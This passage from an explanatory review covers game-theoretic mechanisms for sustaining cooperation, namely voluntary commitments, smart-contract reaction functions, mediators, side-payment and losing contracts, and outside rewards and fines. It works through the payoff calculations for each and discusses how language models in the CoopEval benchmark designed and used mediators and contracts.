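*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a divorce that has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may act alone or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is a dominant choice for both spouses. The payoffs are the same as with the mediator, because flexible lawyers follow the mediator's rule of cooperating if both players have signed up and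 defecting otherwise.

Conditional promises can easily become circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, since each price would have to be lower than the other. They avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the other player's final action, so a flexible lawyer, for example, needs to know only what kind of lawyer the other player has.

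They then prove a *commitment folk theorem*, published in a journal in 2010. For any two-player game, they construct a single set of voluntary commitments that can support any feasible payoffs giving each player at least what that player can secure alone. Unlike Theorem 1, this result also covers outcomes that require a lottery.

Suppose two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Entering is dominant, so both enter and earn 1. No single outcome is better than this for both firms, but a coin flip over which one enters would earn each an average of 5. An adviser couldn't get the firms to follow the coin flip, because the firm told to stay out would earn 1 instead of 0 by entering anyway.

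In the proof, each firm commits by submitting a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, a fixed procedure adds their numbers, drops any whole part and uses the result to draw the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. As long as one firm picks its number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random, so the other firm can't rig the draw. If the firms name different lotteries, each plays its fallback action, which in this game is to enter. A firm that refuses the coin flip therefore expects a payoff of 1 instead of 5.

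For this to help, the players must still agree on a lottery, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge takes substantial coordination. They also limit the theorem to two players because, with more, it is unclear who should see whose commitments.

### Promises written as code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single user controls. Nobody can change the program once it is deployed, so it can serve as a binding promise. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026), each player commits to a *reaction function*, which lists the action that player will take in response to each possible action by the others.

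In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to one of only four reaction functions: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. An outcome can occur only if it fits both players' commitments. If both players match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one matches and the other does the opposite, no outcome fits.

Conditioning on actions thus brings back the circularity that Kalai and colleagues avoided. Gudmundsson and Hougaard deal with it by assuming that each player judges a pair of commitments by the best outcome consistent with both, and prefers any consistent outcome to none. Matching by both players is then an equilibrium that leads to cooperation. A player who switches to always defecting makes the other defect too, and earns 1 instead of 2. Matching also guarantees a player at least 1.

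The result depends on the assumption about the best outcome, since mutual defection also fits the promises. In practice, the program that combines the commitments would have to select the better outcome. One way is to start with everyone cooperating and then adjust each action until it fits the commitments. With two matching players, this procedure stops immediately at cooperation, whereas starting from defection would leave both players there.

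Matching also does worse than delegating to the mediator against someone who always cooperates. A matching player earns 2, while a lone delegator earns 3 because the mediator defects for them, so matching is not a dominant choice.

For public goods, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player commit to matching the average contribution of the others, rounded down. In CoopEval's version, this means contributing only if both other players do. If one player never contributes, the other two stop as well, so nobody can free-ride on them. To enforce the commitments, each player would deposit the maximum contribution in advance, and a program would then pay in the required amount and return the rest. This suits investments and other payments that a program can make itself, but it would be harder to apply to commitments such as delivering good service.

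### Mediators designed by language models

Before CoopEval, researchers had tried mediators mainly on programs that learn by trial and error. McAleer and colleagues were among the first, and a 2023 project let learning agents commit to a mediator that cooperates only if every agent commits. Tewolde and colleagues say nobody had tested mediation with language models.

The models must design the mediator as well as use it. Each model proposes a rule that assigns an action to each possible number of delegators, such as "defect for one, cooperate for two". The mediator takes the assigned action for everyone who delegates, without observing what the other players do. Delegating to the mediator that wins the approval vote then becomes an extra action in the game. Since models answer with percentages, they can also delegate with some probability and act for themselves otherwise.

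In the equilibrium that proves Theorem 1 for mediation, every player proposes the same sound mediator, approves only that mediator and delegates only to it. If another mediator wins the vote, everyone plays the base game's equilibrium. No player gains by voting for a different mediator, because the others wouldn't use it.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposals made delegation by everyone a cooperative Nash equilibrium. Only one of the four possible rules does this in either game, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Tewolde and colleagues report that the rate was about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. The rate there was therefore roughly 58% to 69%, whether the drop is relative or in percentage points.

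GPT-4o's proposals were likely to fail in both of the harder games. Qwen's also tended to fail in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game. A rule for the traveler's dilemma works only if the mediator posts 5 when two players delegate and 4 or less when only one does. In the public goods game, the mediator must contribute the players' units when three delegate and keep them when only two do. A designer who wants to reward partial participation could easily get the two-player case wrong.

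The players adopt only one proposal, so one sound proposal is often enough. In three of the four games, at least one mediator had every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The rate fell outside this range in the public goods game, where three players have to agree.

Delegating proved harder for some models than approving a design. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o had the lowest normalised score in every game, and Qwen had the second lowest in every game except the trust game:

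| Game | All six | Claude, GPT-5.2 and both Geminis | Qwen3 30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| **Trust game** | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The failures are hard to defend as caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to a sound mediator that defects for a lone delegator can't do worse than defecting. In the trust game and the traveler's dilemma, delegating to a sound mediator with a similar fallback is the worse choice only if the other player cooperates at least partly without delegating, which a selfish player has little reason to do. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was dominant and still submitted a lottery, as it tended to do with no mechanism.

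Such a lottery also hurts the partner. Suppose one player always delegates, and the other delegates 70% of the time and defects otherwise. Both earn 1.7 on average, because the mediator cooperates only when both delegate.

A partner's mistake can occasionally raise a player's payoff, though. Claude averaged 2.08 in the prisoner's dilemma, more than the 2 it could earn through mutual delegation, so it must sometimes have earned 3 from a partner who cooperated without delegating or who delegated to a badly designed mediator.

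Unreliable delegators do the most damage in the public goods game, where one player's failure to delegate can reduce everyone's payoff to 1. In a two-player game, a configuration such as Claude has a two-thirds chance of a reliable partner, meaning one other than GPT-4o or Qwen. With two partners, the chance that both are reliable falls to four in nine. This probably explains much of the low score, along with the weaker proposals and the difficulty of agreeing on one.

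Under selection, models that delegate to the mediator gain population share from those that fail to. After replicator dynamics, the average payoff reached the level of full cooperation in all four games, whereas the opposite happened without a mechanism.

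## Contracts that move payoffs between players

A contract changes the payoffs of the players' actions but leaves them free to choose what to do. The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*, which dealt with activities that affect other people, such as a factory whose smoke drifts over its neighbours. Coase argued that if people can bargain freely and enforce their agreements, they will agree on the arrangement with the greatest total value, because those who gain from it can compensate those who lose.

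Jackson and Wilkie (2000) make the general argument in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. If an action costs one person y and is worth a larger amount, x, to another, then any payment between y and x for taking it leaves both better off. In the running example, cooperating costs a player 1 and is worth 2 to the partner, so a payment of 1.5 would leave each better off by 0.5. Jackson and Wilkie see the same logic in donors who match other people's gifts to a radio station, and in fishing and pollution treaties that include payments between countries.

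### How large the payment must be

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player t:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If both players defect, their payments cancel, and if both cooperate, nobody pays anything. Player 1 does better by cooperating against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − t, and against a defector if t > 1. Both conditions hold exactly when t > 1, which makes cooperating strictly dominant. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium of the signed game, although the players can still both end up defecting by refusing to sign.

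In the three-player public goods game, a contract can require each free-rider to pay t, split equally between the other two players. A player's own choice doesn't affect what they receive from the others, so keeping the unit still gains them 0.5 before the payment. Contributing is therefore dominant when t exceeds 0.5.

The trust game needs a much larger payment:

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps everything |
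|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 invests** | 10, 10 | t, 20 − t |
| **Player 1 holds back** | 6 − t, 2 + t | 4, 4 |

Player 2 earns 10 by sharing with an investor and 20 − t by keeping everything, so sharing is dominant only if t exceeds 10. Investing is dominant for player 1 once t exceeds 4. When t is between 4 and 10, player 1 invests and player 2 keeps the proceeds and pays the charge. At t = 5, for example, player 1 ends with 5 and player 2 with 15. Under this contract the players earn the full total of 20, but most of the gain goes to player 2.

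In the traveler's dilemma, suppose a seller who posts any price below 5 pays a charge t. Setting t to 1 is enough to make it an equilibrium for both sellers to post 5, because undercutting a rival at 5 gains only 1. For 5 to be dominant, it must also be the best response to a rival who posts a lower price. Against a rival at 4, a price of 3 earns 5 before the charge and a price of 5 earns 2, so t has to exceed 3.

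| Game | Full cooperation is an equilibrium from | Cooperating is strictly dominant above | Each player's gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Trust game** | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The payment has to match what a player would gain by defecting. The trust game is the only game in which that gain is larger than the gain from full cooperation.

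Tewolde and colleagues prove Theorem 1 with a contract that works without this tailoring. Each player who plays their part of the desired outcome collects M from every other player, where M is 1 more than the largest difference between any two of a player's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that difference is 3, so M is 4. A lone cooperator then earns 4 and a lone defector earns −1. If both cooperate, their payments cancel and each still earns 2.

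The rest of the proof follows the one for mediation, except that players sign a contract instead of delegating. If anyone refuses to sign, everyone plays the base game's equilibrium, so a player who refuses in the prisoner's dilemma earns 1 instead of 2.

### Promises that players make alone

These contracts bind nobody until everyone has signed. Suppose instead that player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma alone makes a binding promise to pay 2 units after defecting. Player 1 will then cooperate, player 2 will defect without owing anything, and player 1 will end with 0.

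A promise to pay the *other* player for cooperating looks safer, and it is closer to Coase's bargain. Jackson and Wilkie asked whether self-interested players would make such promises if each could choose their own before the game. In their example, two people can each supply one unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them, the second is worth 3, and supplying a unit costs 5. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

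| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for contributing, contributing becomes the dominant strategy. A player who contributes earns 2 instead of 1.5 if the other contributes, and 1.5 instead of 0 if the other free-rides, so both contribute.

But player 1 can earn 2.5 instead of 2 by making a different promise. Yamada's *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (2003) analyzes the same payoffs in a model where players can also refuse payments. Player 1 refuses any money from player 2 and promises to pay 1.5 only if player 2 contributes and player 1 does not. Player 1 then prefers not to contribute whatever player 2 does, earning 2.5 instead of 2 if player 2 contributes and 0 instead of −1 if player 2 does not. Player 2 can foresee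 this and still contributes, because contributing earns 0.5 and not contributing earns 0.

In Jackson and Wilkie's own model, players can't refuse money. This makes little difference because a player can cancel an offer by promising to return the same amount, as *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) points out.

Player 1's promise needs to be only a little more than 1, so either player can secure nearly 3 by cancelling the other's promise and making this one. Mutual contribution produces only 4 in total, which can't give both players nearly 3. So whatever promises would lead to mutual contribution, at least one player will want to change theirs. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that players use promises to steer the game to their own advantage, which may not produce the largest total.

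In this example, contributing costs a player 2 if the other contributes and 1 if the other doesn't. Each player is therefore tempted to free-ride and pay the other only 1 to contribute.

The result depends on the payoffs, though Tewolde and colleagues cite it as if it held for the prisoner's dilemma in general. In their version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects. A player who defects and pays the partner slightly more than 1 to cooperate keeps slightly less than the 2 that each player gets from mutual cooperation.

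If each player promises exactly 1 for the other's cooperation, neither can gain by changing their promise. Whatever player 1 promises, player 2 can defect and earn at least 2 if player 1 cooperates, or at least 1 if player 1 defects. The players' combined payoff is at most 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so player 1 can get no more than 2 in either. The same argument applies to player 2.

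This arrangement is fragile, though. With promises of exactly 1, cooperating and defecting give each player the same payoff, so neither has a reason to prefer cooperating. Larger promises would give them a reason but wouldn't last. If each promised 2, either player could cut their own promise to just over 1, still get the other's cooperation and keep the difference.

Separate promises can even spoil a game that already has a good equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, use a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

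| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when only driver 1 swerves, and this outcome is an equilibrium. But if driver 1 promises to pay driver 2 a sum of 20 in that outcome, swerving while driver 2 goes straight becomes worse for driver 1 than a crash, so driver 1 will go straight whatever driver 2 does. Driver 2 then does best by swerving, so driver 1 never pays the 20 and earns 2 instead of 1, while the total falls from 3 to 2.

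Yamada reports that Jackson and Wilkie found that with three or more players, separate promises can support any outcome with the largest total payoff. Their negative result for two players therefore doesn't apply to CoopEval's public goods game.

### Promises that depend on each other

Yamada's remedy makes each promise depend on the others. Each player announces what they will pay and a rule for accepting payments. Players accept only if everyone has made exactly the promises they expected, and no payment takes effect unless everyone accepts. If player 1 now promises 1.5, player 2 rejects it and all the promises lapse. The players then play the original game, where both free-ride, and player 1 gets 0 instead of 2.

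The right to refuse payments is not enough by itself. Player 1's profitable deviation occurs in a version of Yamada's model where players could accept or reject each payment, but acceptance did not depend on what others had promised.

Yamada proves that when the promises are tied together, any number of players can reach the largest total payoff in equilibrium. This remains true if no player may promise more than they earn in the outcome the promise applies to, provided the agreed payoffs aren't negative. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* describes a similar result by Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva, whose more general contracting game always has efficient equilibria.

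Neither result determines how the players divide the gain. Yamada's equilibria include every division of the total in which each player gets at least what some equilibrium of the original game would give them. In the running example, these divisions range from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1.

The procedure for proposing contracts can determine how players divide the total payoff. Tewolde and colleagues mention contract designs, including one that Haupt and colleagues published in 2024, that rule out every equilibrium with less than the maximum total payoff but can divide that total very unequally. For example, suppose only player 1 may propose a contract, and player 2 can only accept or refuse it. Player 1 offers a contract that punishes defection heavily and transfers 0.99 from player 2 to player 1. Player 2 signs, because signing yields 1.01 and refusing yields 1. Player 1 ends with 2.99.

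Payments can also sustain outcomes that no other mechanism in CoopEval can. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which player 1 chooses between two actions. The first gives player 2 a payoff of 10 and player 1 nothing, and the second gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 nothing. A selfish player 1 chooses the second. Repetition or a mediator can't change this, because no outcome of the game gives player 1 more than 1. But if player 2 promises to pay 5 for the first action, both end with 5.

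### Paying in small steps

Geffner and colleagues start from a game in which one player needs compensation to take part at all:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to play A. If both played B, their payoffs would total 7, and player 1 could easily compensate player 2. But player 1 has no reason to promise more than it takes to get player 2 to play B. If player 2 expects player 1 to play B, player 2 gets −2 by playing A, so a promise of just over 1 makes B the better reply. Player 2 would end up with about −2, which is worse than the 0 in the original equilibrium.

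One solution is to let any player veto all the promises once they are public. Player 1 then promises 6, both players accept, and they end with payoffs of 4 and 3. If player 1 promises less, player 2 vetoes the promises and both play A. Geffner and colleagues think such a veto is usually unrealistic because it lets a player cancel other people's binding commitments.

Instead, they propose limiting how much anyone can promise at a time. In each round, players may add promises up to the limit, and everyone must then agree before another round can begin. With a limit of 1, player 1 promises 1 unit in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs when both play B from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. If player 1 stops early, player 2 ends the negotiation and both play A.

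The limit keeps that threat credible. A player who leaves A while the other stays there loses 2, so a promise of 1 can't stop both players choosing A from being an equilibrium. Without the limit, a player could escape punishment with one very large promise, as driver 1 did in the game of chicken. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up its weapons gradually so that neither is ever exposed to a sudden attack.

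They prove that this works for any finite game, apart from some degenerate cases. Starting from an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach the largest total payoff and divide it in any way that leaves each of them better off than in that equilibrium.

The players still have to agree on how to divide the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split, for when there is no explicit agreement. They also argue that the process can do little harm, since any player can stop it after the first small promises.

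### Giving up payoff instead of paying it

A contract can also deter defection by making a defector give up some payoff that nobody else receives. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) calls these *losing contracts*. In its example, two suspects agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years in prison.

Fligler sets the loss at the largest gain from defecting plus 1, which is 2 in the running example:

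| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating is dominant, as it is when the defector pays the partner 2. Fligler shows that each player has reason to sign if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs. He calls signing strictly dominant, though "weakly dominant" is more accurate, because signing makes no difference when someone else refuses.

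The main advantage of losing contracts is that they protect against groups that defect together. When defectors pay the other players, such a group gets some of its own money back, but with a losing contract it gets none back. Fligler proves that, for a class of prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players, full cooperation is the only strong equilibrium under a losing contract, even if group members can share their payoffs.

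The disadvantage of making a defector lose 2 units, rather than pay them to the other player, appears when someone defects by mistake. If player 2 does so, player 1 gets 0, whereas a payment of 2 units would have fully covered player 1's loss. The contract also destroys 2 units of the pair's total each time a player defects. It suits players who rarely make mistakes or who have no practical way to pay each other.

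### An experiment with people

In 1999, James Andreoni and Hal Varian proposed letting each player in a prisoner's dilemma offer to pay the other for cooperating. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) tested this kind of scheme. Each player first chose a binding amount to pay the other for cooperating. Both then saw the amounts and played the game. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
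|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 10, 13 | 2, 15 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 13, 2 | 7, 6 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gains 3 by defecting, so player 2 must offer at least 3 for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. Player 1 must offer player 2 at least 2. Larger offers are needed to rule out mutual defection, because if the other player defects, cooperating lowers player 1's payoff by 5 and player 2's by 4. If player 2 offers between 3 and 5 and player 1 offers between 2 and 4, both outcomes are equilibria. The players then face something like the stag hunt, in which each wants to cooperate if the other will.

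These payoffs avoid the problem that Jackson and Wilkie found. Player 1 would have to pay player 2 more than 4 to get player 2 to cooperate while player 1 defects. That would leave player 1 with less than 9, below the 10 from mutual cooperation.

Participants cooperated much more often when they could offer payments, and mutual cooperation was most likely when the two offers were identical. Equal payments of 3.5, for example, cancel out when both players cooperate, leaving them with their original payoffs of 10 and 13. Identical offers may also have signaled that both players meant to cooperate, which would matter in a game with two equilibria.

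### Contracts designed by language models

In earlier work from 2023 and 2024, two groups gave language models contracts to use. CoopEval has the models write the contracts as well. Each contract assigns a whole number to each action, and the same numbers apply to every player. A player who takes an action with a positive number receives that amount from the others in equal shares, while a player who takes one with a negative number pays the others the corresponding amount. The models propose contracts and vote on them, then each decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them sign.

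A player who switches actions changes their own payment by the difference between the two actions' numbers, so this difference has to reach the thresholds above. In the public goods game it must exceed 0.5, and because the numbers are whole, any contract that favours contributing at all makes it dominant. 94% of the proposals did so. Models had found it comparatively hard to design a mediator for this game, which requires the right response to partial participation, whereas a contract only has to reward the right action.

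In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposals made cooperation dominant. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the remaining 19% to Qwen, whose contracts made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant. Because the numbers are whole, this can happen only if the difference is exactly 1, so Qwen's contracts seem to have exactly offset the gain from defecting, leaving players indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

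Claude's contracts had a similar problem in the traveler's dilemma. They were likely to make full cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant. A charge of 1 or 2 on every price below 5 would have this effect.

Most models had the most trouble with the trust game, where Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%. The difference between the contract's two numbers has to be at least 10, and a designer who looks only at player 1's choice might stop at 5. A difference of 5 leads player 1 to invest and both players to earn more than 4, but the contract counts as a failure because player 2 still keeps everything.

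Models could also propose contracts that reward the wrong action. One of the paper's sample prompts contains two rival proposals, one paying 5 for action A0 and charging 8 for A1, and the other charging 6 for A0 and paying 11 for A1. In all three dilemmas with two actions, A0 is cooperation, so the second contract would pay players to defect in those games.

Bad proposals did limited damage because the players could vote them down. In every game except the trust game, the players unanimously approved at least one contract 70% to 90% of the time. The trust game may have been harder because its players want different contracts. Under a charge of 5, player 1 earns 5 and player 2 earns 15, while under a charge of 11 both earn 10. Once a contract had won the vote, the rate at which all the players signed it was even higher than the rate of unanimous approval.

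Signing also made the remaining choice easy, because under a sound contract each player simply takes the action that pays more. GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to a good mediator, both had higher average scores under contracts. GPT-4o's rose from 0.24 to 0.45, still the lowest of the six. Qwen's rose from 0.58 to 0.78, but only because of a large gain in the public goods game. The normalised scores were:

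| Game | All six | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-R | Gemini-B | Qwen3 30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.88 | −0.31 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| **Trust game** | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

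Contracts were the only mechanism that did not resolve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen, which both averaged about 3.5 out of a possible 5. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, especially in games more complex than these.

### Scores above 1 and Claude's losses

Several scores in the table are above 1, the score when everyone cooperates. CoopEval's contracts treat all players alike, so payments cancel when everyone takes the same action, and a model can earn extra only when the players act differently. For example, under the contract from the proof of Theorem 1, a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma while the other defects earns 4, for a score of 3, and the defector earns −1, for a score of −2.

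When payments are large, a mistake therefore greatly lowers one player's payoff and greatly raises another's. A winning contract in one of the sample prompts pays 18 for A0 and charges 3 for A1. If the players of the prisoner's dilemma chose different actions under it, the cooperator would end with 21 and the defector with −18. In the trust game, a model playing as player 2 can also score above 1 without anyone making a mistake, by keeping the proceeds and paying a charge below 10.

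Claude had the most extreme result in the public goods game. It averaged 0.846 points over three runs, with a standard error of 0.624, which is less than the 1 point everyone gets if nobody contributes. The average across all six configurations was 1.438, with a standard error of 0.003, so the players must have produced nearly the same total in every run. The variation in Claude's payoff therefore came from payments between models.

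Claude's mean and standard error would come out as reported if it earned about 1.47 in each of two runs and −0.40 in the third. The results for Qwen and the two Gemini configurations are consistent with two ordinary runs and one unusually good one. If that is what happened, their gains in the good run add up to 1.84 points, almost exactly the 1.87 that Claude lost in its bad run. A few contracts with very large payments could explain this, since the prompt sets no upper limit on payment size.

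Tewolde and colleagues' only explanation is that Claude can sometimes be "overly nice" under contracts. This can be true only for some contracts. If a contract pays more for contributing than for keeping, a contributor receives at least as much as they pay, so being nice causes no net loss from the contract's payments. Claude could have lost heavily by contributing under a contract that rewarded keeping. It could also have lost by keeping its unit under a contract that rewarded contributing, which would be a mistake rather than niceness. It is impossible to tell from the averages which of these happened.

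Either way, the result is weak evidence of how Claude usually behaves with contracts. It scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in the other three games.

Selection removes most of these windfalls, because a model can earn them only while others keep paying. After replicator dynamics, the average payoff was at or very close to the full-cooperation level in all four games. Gemini-B's score across the games fell from 1.14 to 1.00. In the public goods game, Qwen started with the highest average, 1.78 points, but its fitness was 1.47, below the 1.5 that each player earns under full cooperation.

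## Outside rewards, fines and punishment

A contract moves payoff between players who have agreed to it. An outsider with money or authority can also pay players who cooperate or fine players who defect. Payments from outside break the condition set by Tewolde and colleagues that a mechanism must not create utility. It is less clear whether fines should be allowed. Read literally, the condition allows them because it doesn't prohibit destroying utility. But players can't refuse a fine and play the original game instead, as they can with a contract.

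### What an outsider has to pay

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who wants the players of a game to reach a particular outcome but can't change the rules, ban actions or take money from anyone. Their examples are a network manager who can't rewrite the communication protocol and a broker who can't change how an auction house sells its goods. The outsider can only promise the players payments that depend on what they do. The players must trust these promises, and the outsider must be able to see which actions they took. The outsider assumes only that the players avoid dominated actions.

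In the running example, suppose the outsider promises a cooperator 1 unit if the other player cooperates too, and 2 units if the other player defects:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns a player the same as defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other player defects, so it is weakly dominant. Both players cooperate, and the outsider pays 2 in total. To make cooperating strictly dominant, the outsider has to pay each player slightly more than 1, or just over 2 in total. Mutual cooperation raises the players' joint payoff from 2 to 4, so the outsider spends at least as much as cooperation adds.

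Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a general formula for the lowest possible cost, using weak dominance. If z is the outcome the outsider wants, the cost is

k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [u_i(x_i, z_−i) − u_i(z)].

The formula adds up the most that each player could gain by deviating from z while the others stick to it. The outsider can't pay less, because some player would then prefer to deviate. The outsider may also need to promise large sums for outcomes other than z, but these cost nothing if the players reach z.

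The formula gives these costs for full cooperation in the four dilemmas:

| Game | Cost to the outsider | Players' joint gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 2 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 2 | 6 |
| **Trust game** | 10 | 12 |

Securing cooperation in the traveler's dilemma costs the outsider little, because undercutting a rival who posts 5 gains only 1. The outsider can promise a seller who posts 5 a payment of 1 if the rival also posts 5, 3 if the rival posts 4 or 3, and 2 if the rival posts 2. Posting 5 is then weakly dominant, and when both sellers do so, the outsider pays each of them only 1. In the trust game, the outsider's whole payment of 10 goes to player 2, who ends with 20, while player 1 ends with 10.

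An outsider who cares only about money would not pay 2 to create a gain of 2 for other people. The outsider could recover the cost by charging both players of the prisoner's dilemma 1 unit whatever they do. A cooperator's reward would then cancel the charge, while a player who defected against a cooperator would lose 1. This amounts to fining defectors, and it requires the power to collect money, which this outsider lacks.

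### Promises that never fall due

The cost in the formula is zero when z is already a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that these are the only outcomes an outsider can secure for free. Their example has two users who each choose a fast or a slow service provider. If both choose the same one, it serves each of them at half speed:

| | User 2 picks fast | User 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
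| **User 1 picks fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **User 1 picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the two users to choose different providers. Both ways of doing this are equilibria, but the users may fail to coordinate on one. So the outsider promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both pick fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both pick slow. Picking fast is now dominant for user 1, who earns 13 instead of 4 if user 2 picks fast and 6 instead of 2 if user 2 picks slow. Picking slow is likewise dominant for user 2. User 1 therefore picks fast and user 2 picks slow, so the outsider pays nothing.

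Such large promises are risky if the users can pay each other. User 1 could offer user 2 a payment of 3 to pick fast as well. The outsider would then owe 10, and after the side payment user 1 would have 10 and user 2 would have 6, more than the 6 and 4 they earn on different providers. Smaller promises avoid this. Promising 1 to user 1 and 4 to user 2 is enough for weak dominance, and the users would then earn at most 8 in total by sharing a provider, less than the 10 they earn on different ones.

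Promises of payment that never fall due can't produce cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation is not an equilibrium there. They can help once another mechanism has made cooperation an equilibrium. With a mediator in the trust game, for example, delegating is an equilibrium but not a dominant choice for player 1, who would do better to invest directly if player 2 shared without delegating. An outsider can promise to pay player 1 an extra 4 for delegating when player 2 shares without delegating. Delegating is then weakly dominant for both players, and since player 2 delegates too, the outsider never has to pay.

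Promises of any size can fail when players have private information. In another example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, the outsider wants a player to choose U in one situation and D in another, but can't tell which situation the player is in. U earns 7 less than D in the first situation and 1 more in the second. The same promises would therefore have to favour U over D by at least 7 and D over U by at least 1, which is impossible.

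### Fines

In the running example, a fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation strictly dominant, as does a losing contract of that size. Both players cooperate, so nobody pays the fine and each keeps 2. The outsider who relies on rewards has to pay them every time the players cooperate, whereas an authority that relies on fines only has to be ready to collect them.

The authority needs power over players who never agreed to the fine, and Monderer and Tennenholtz exclude this power from their model. The players in this example would have reason to agree, since the fine raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2. But an authority that doesn't need their consent can also set a bad fine. If it fines defectors only 0.5, defecting remains dominant and each player ends with 0.5, less than with no fine. With a contract, players can refuse to sign if the terms are bad. A marketplace that makes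 sellers accept its penalties before they join is closer to a contract, since a seller who objects can stay away.

Fines also reduce cooperators' payoffs when the authority sometimes fines them by mistake. If it catches only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 2 to outweigh the gain of 1 from defecting. If it also wrongly fines one cooperator in ten, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 2.5. Each cooperator then loses more than 0.25 on average.

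### Why selfish players would not punish

Players can also punish one another without an outsider. In a repeated game, they do this by defecting in later rounds. Here, they instead give up some of their own payoff to reduce another player's as soon as they see what that player did.

Suppose each unit spent on punishment takes 3 units from its target. A free-rider in CoopEval's public goods game gains 0.5, so one of the two contributors could remove that gain by spending 0.2, which takes 0.6 from the free-rider. But each contributor earns 1, and punishing would reduce the punisher's payoff to 0.8. As in the prisoner's dilemma with costly punishment, a selfish player would not punish, so the option to do so changes nothing in a one-shot game.

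Contributors who want a free-rider punished would each still prefer that another contributor pay for the punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* calls this a second-order dilemma, because enforcing cooperation is also a contribution to the group, and others can free-ride on it.

### What people do

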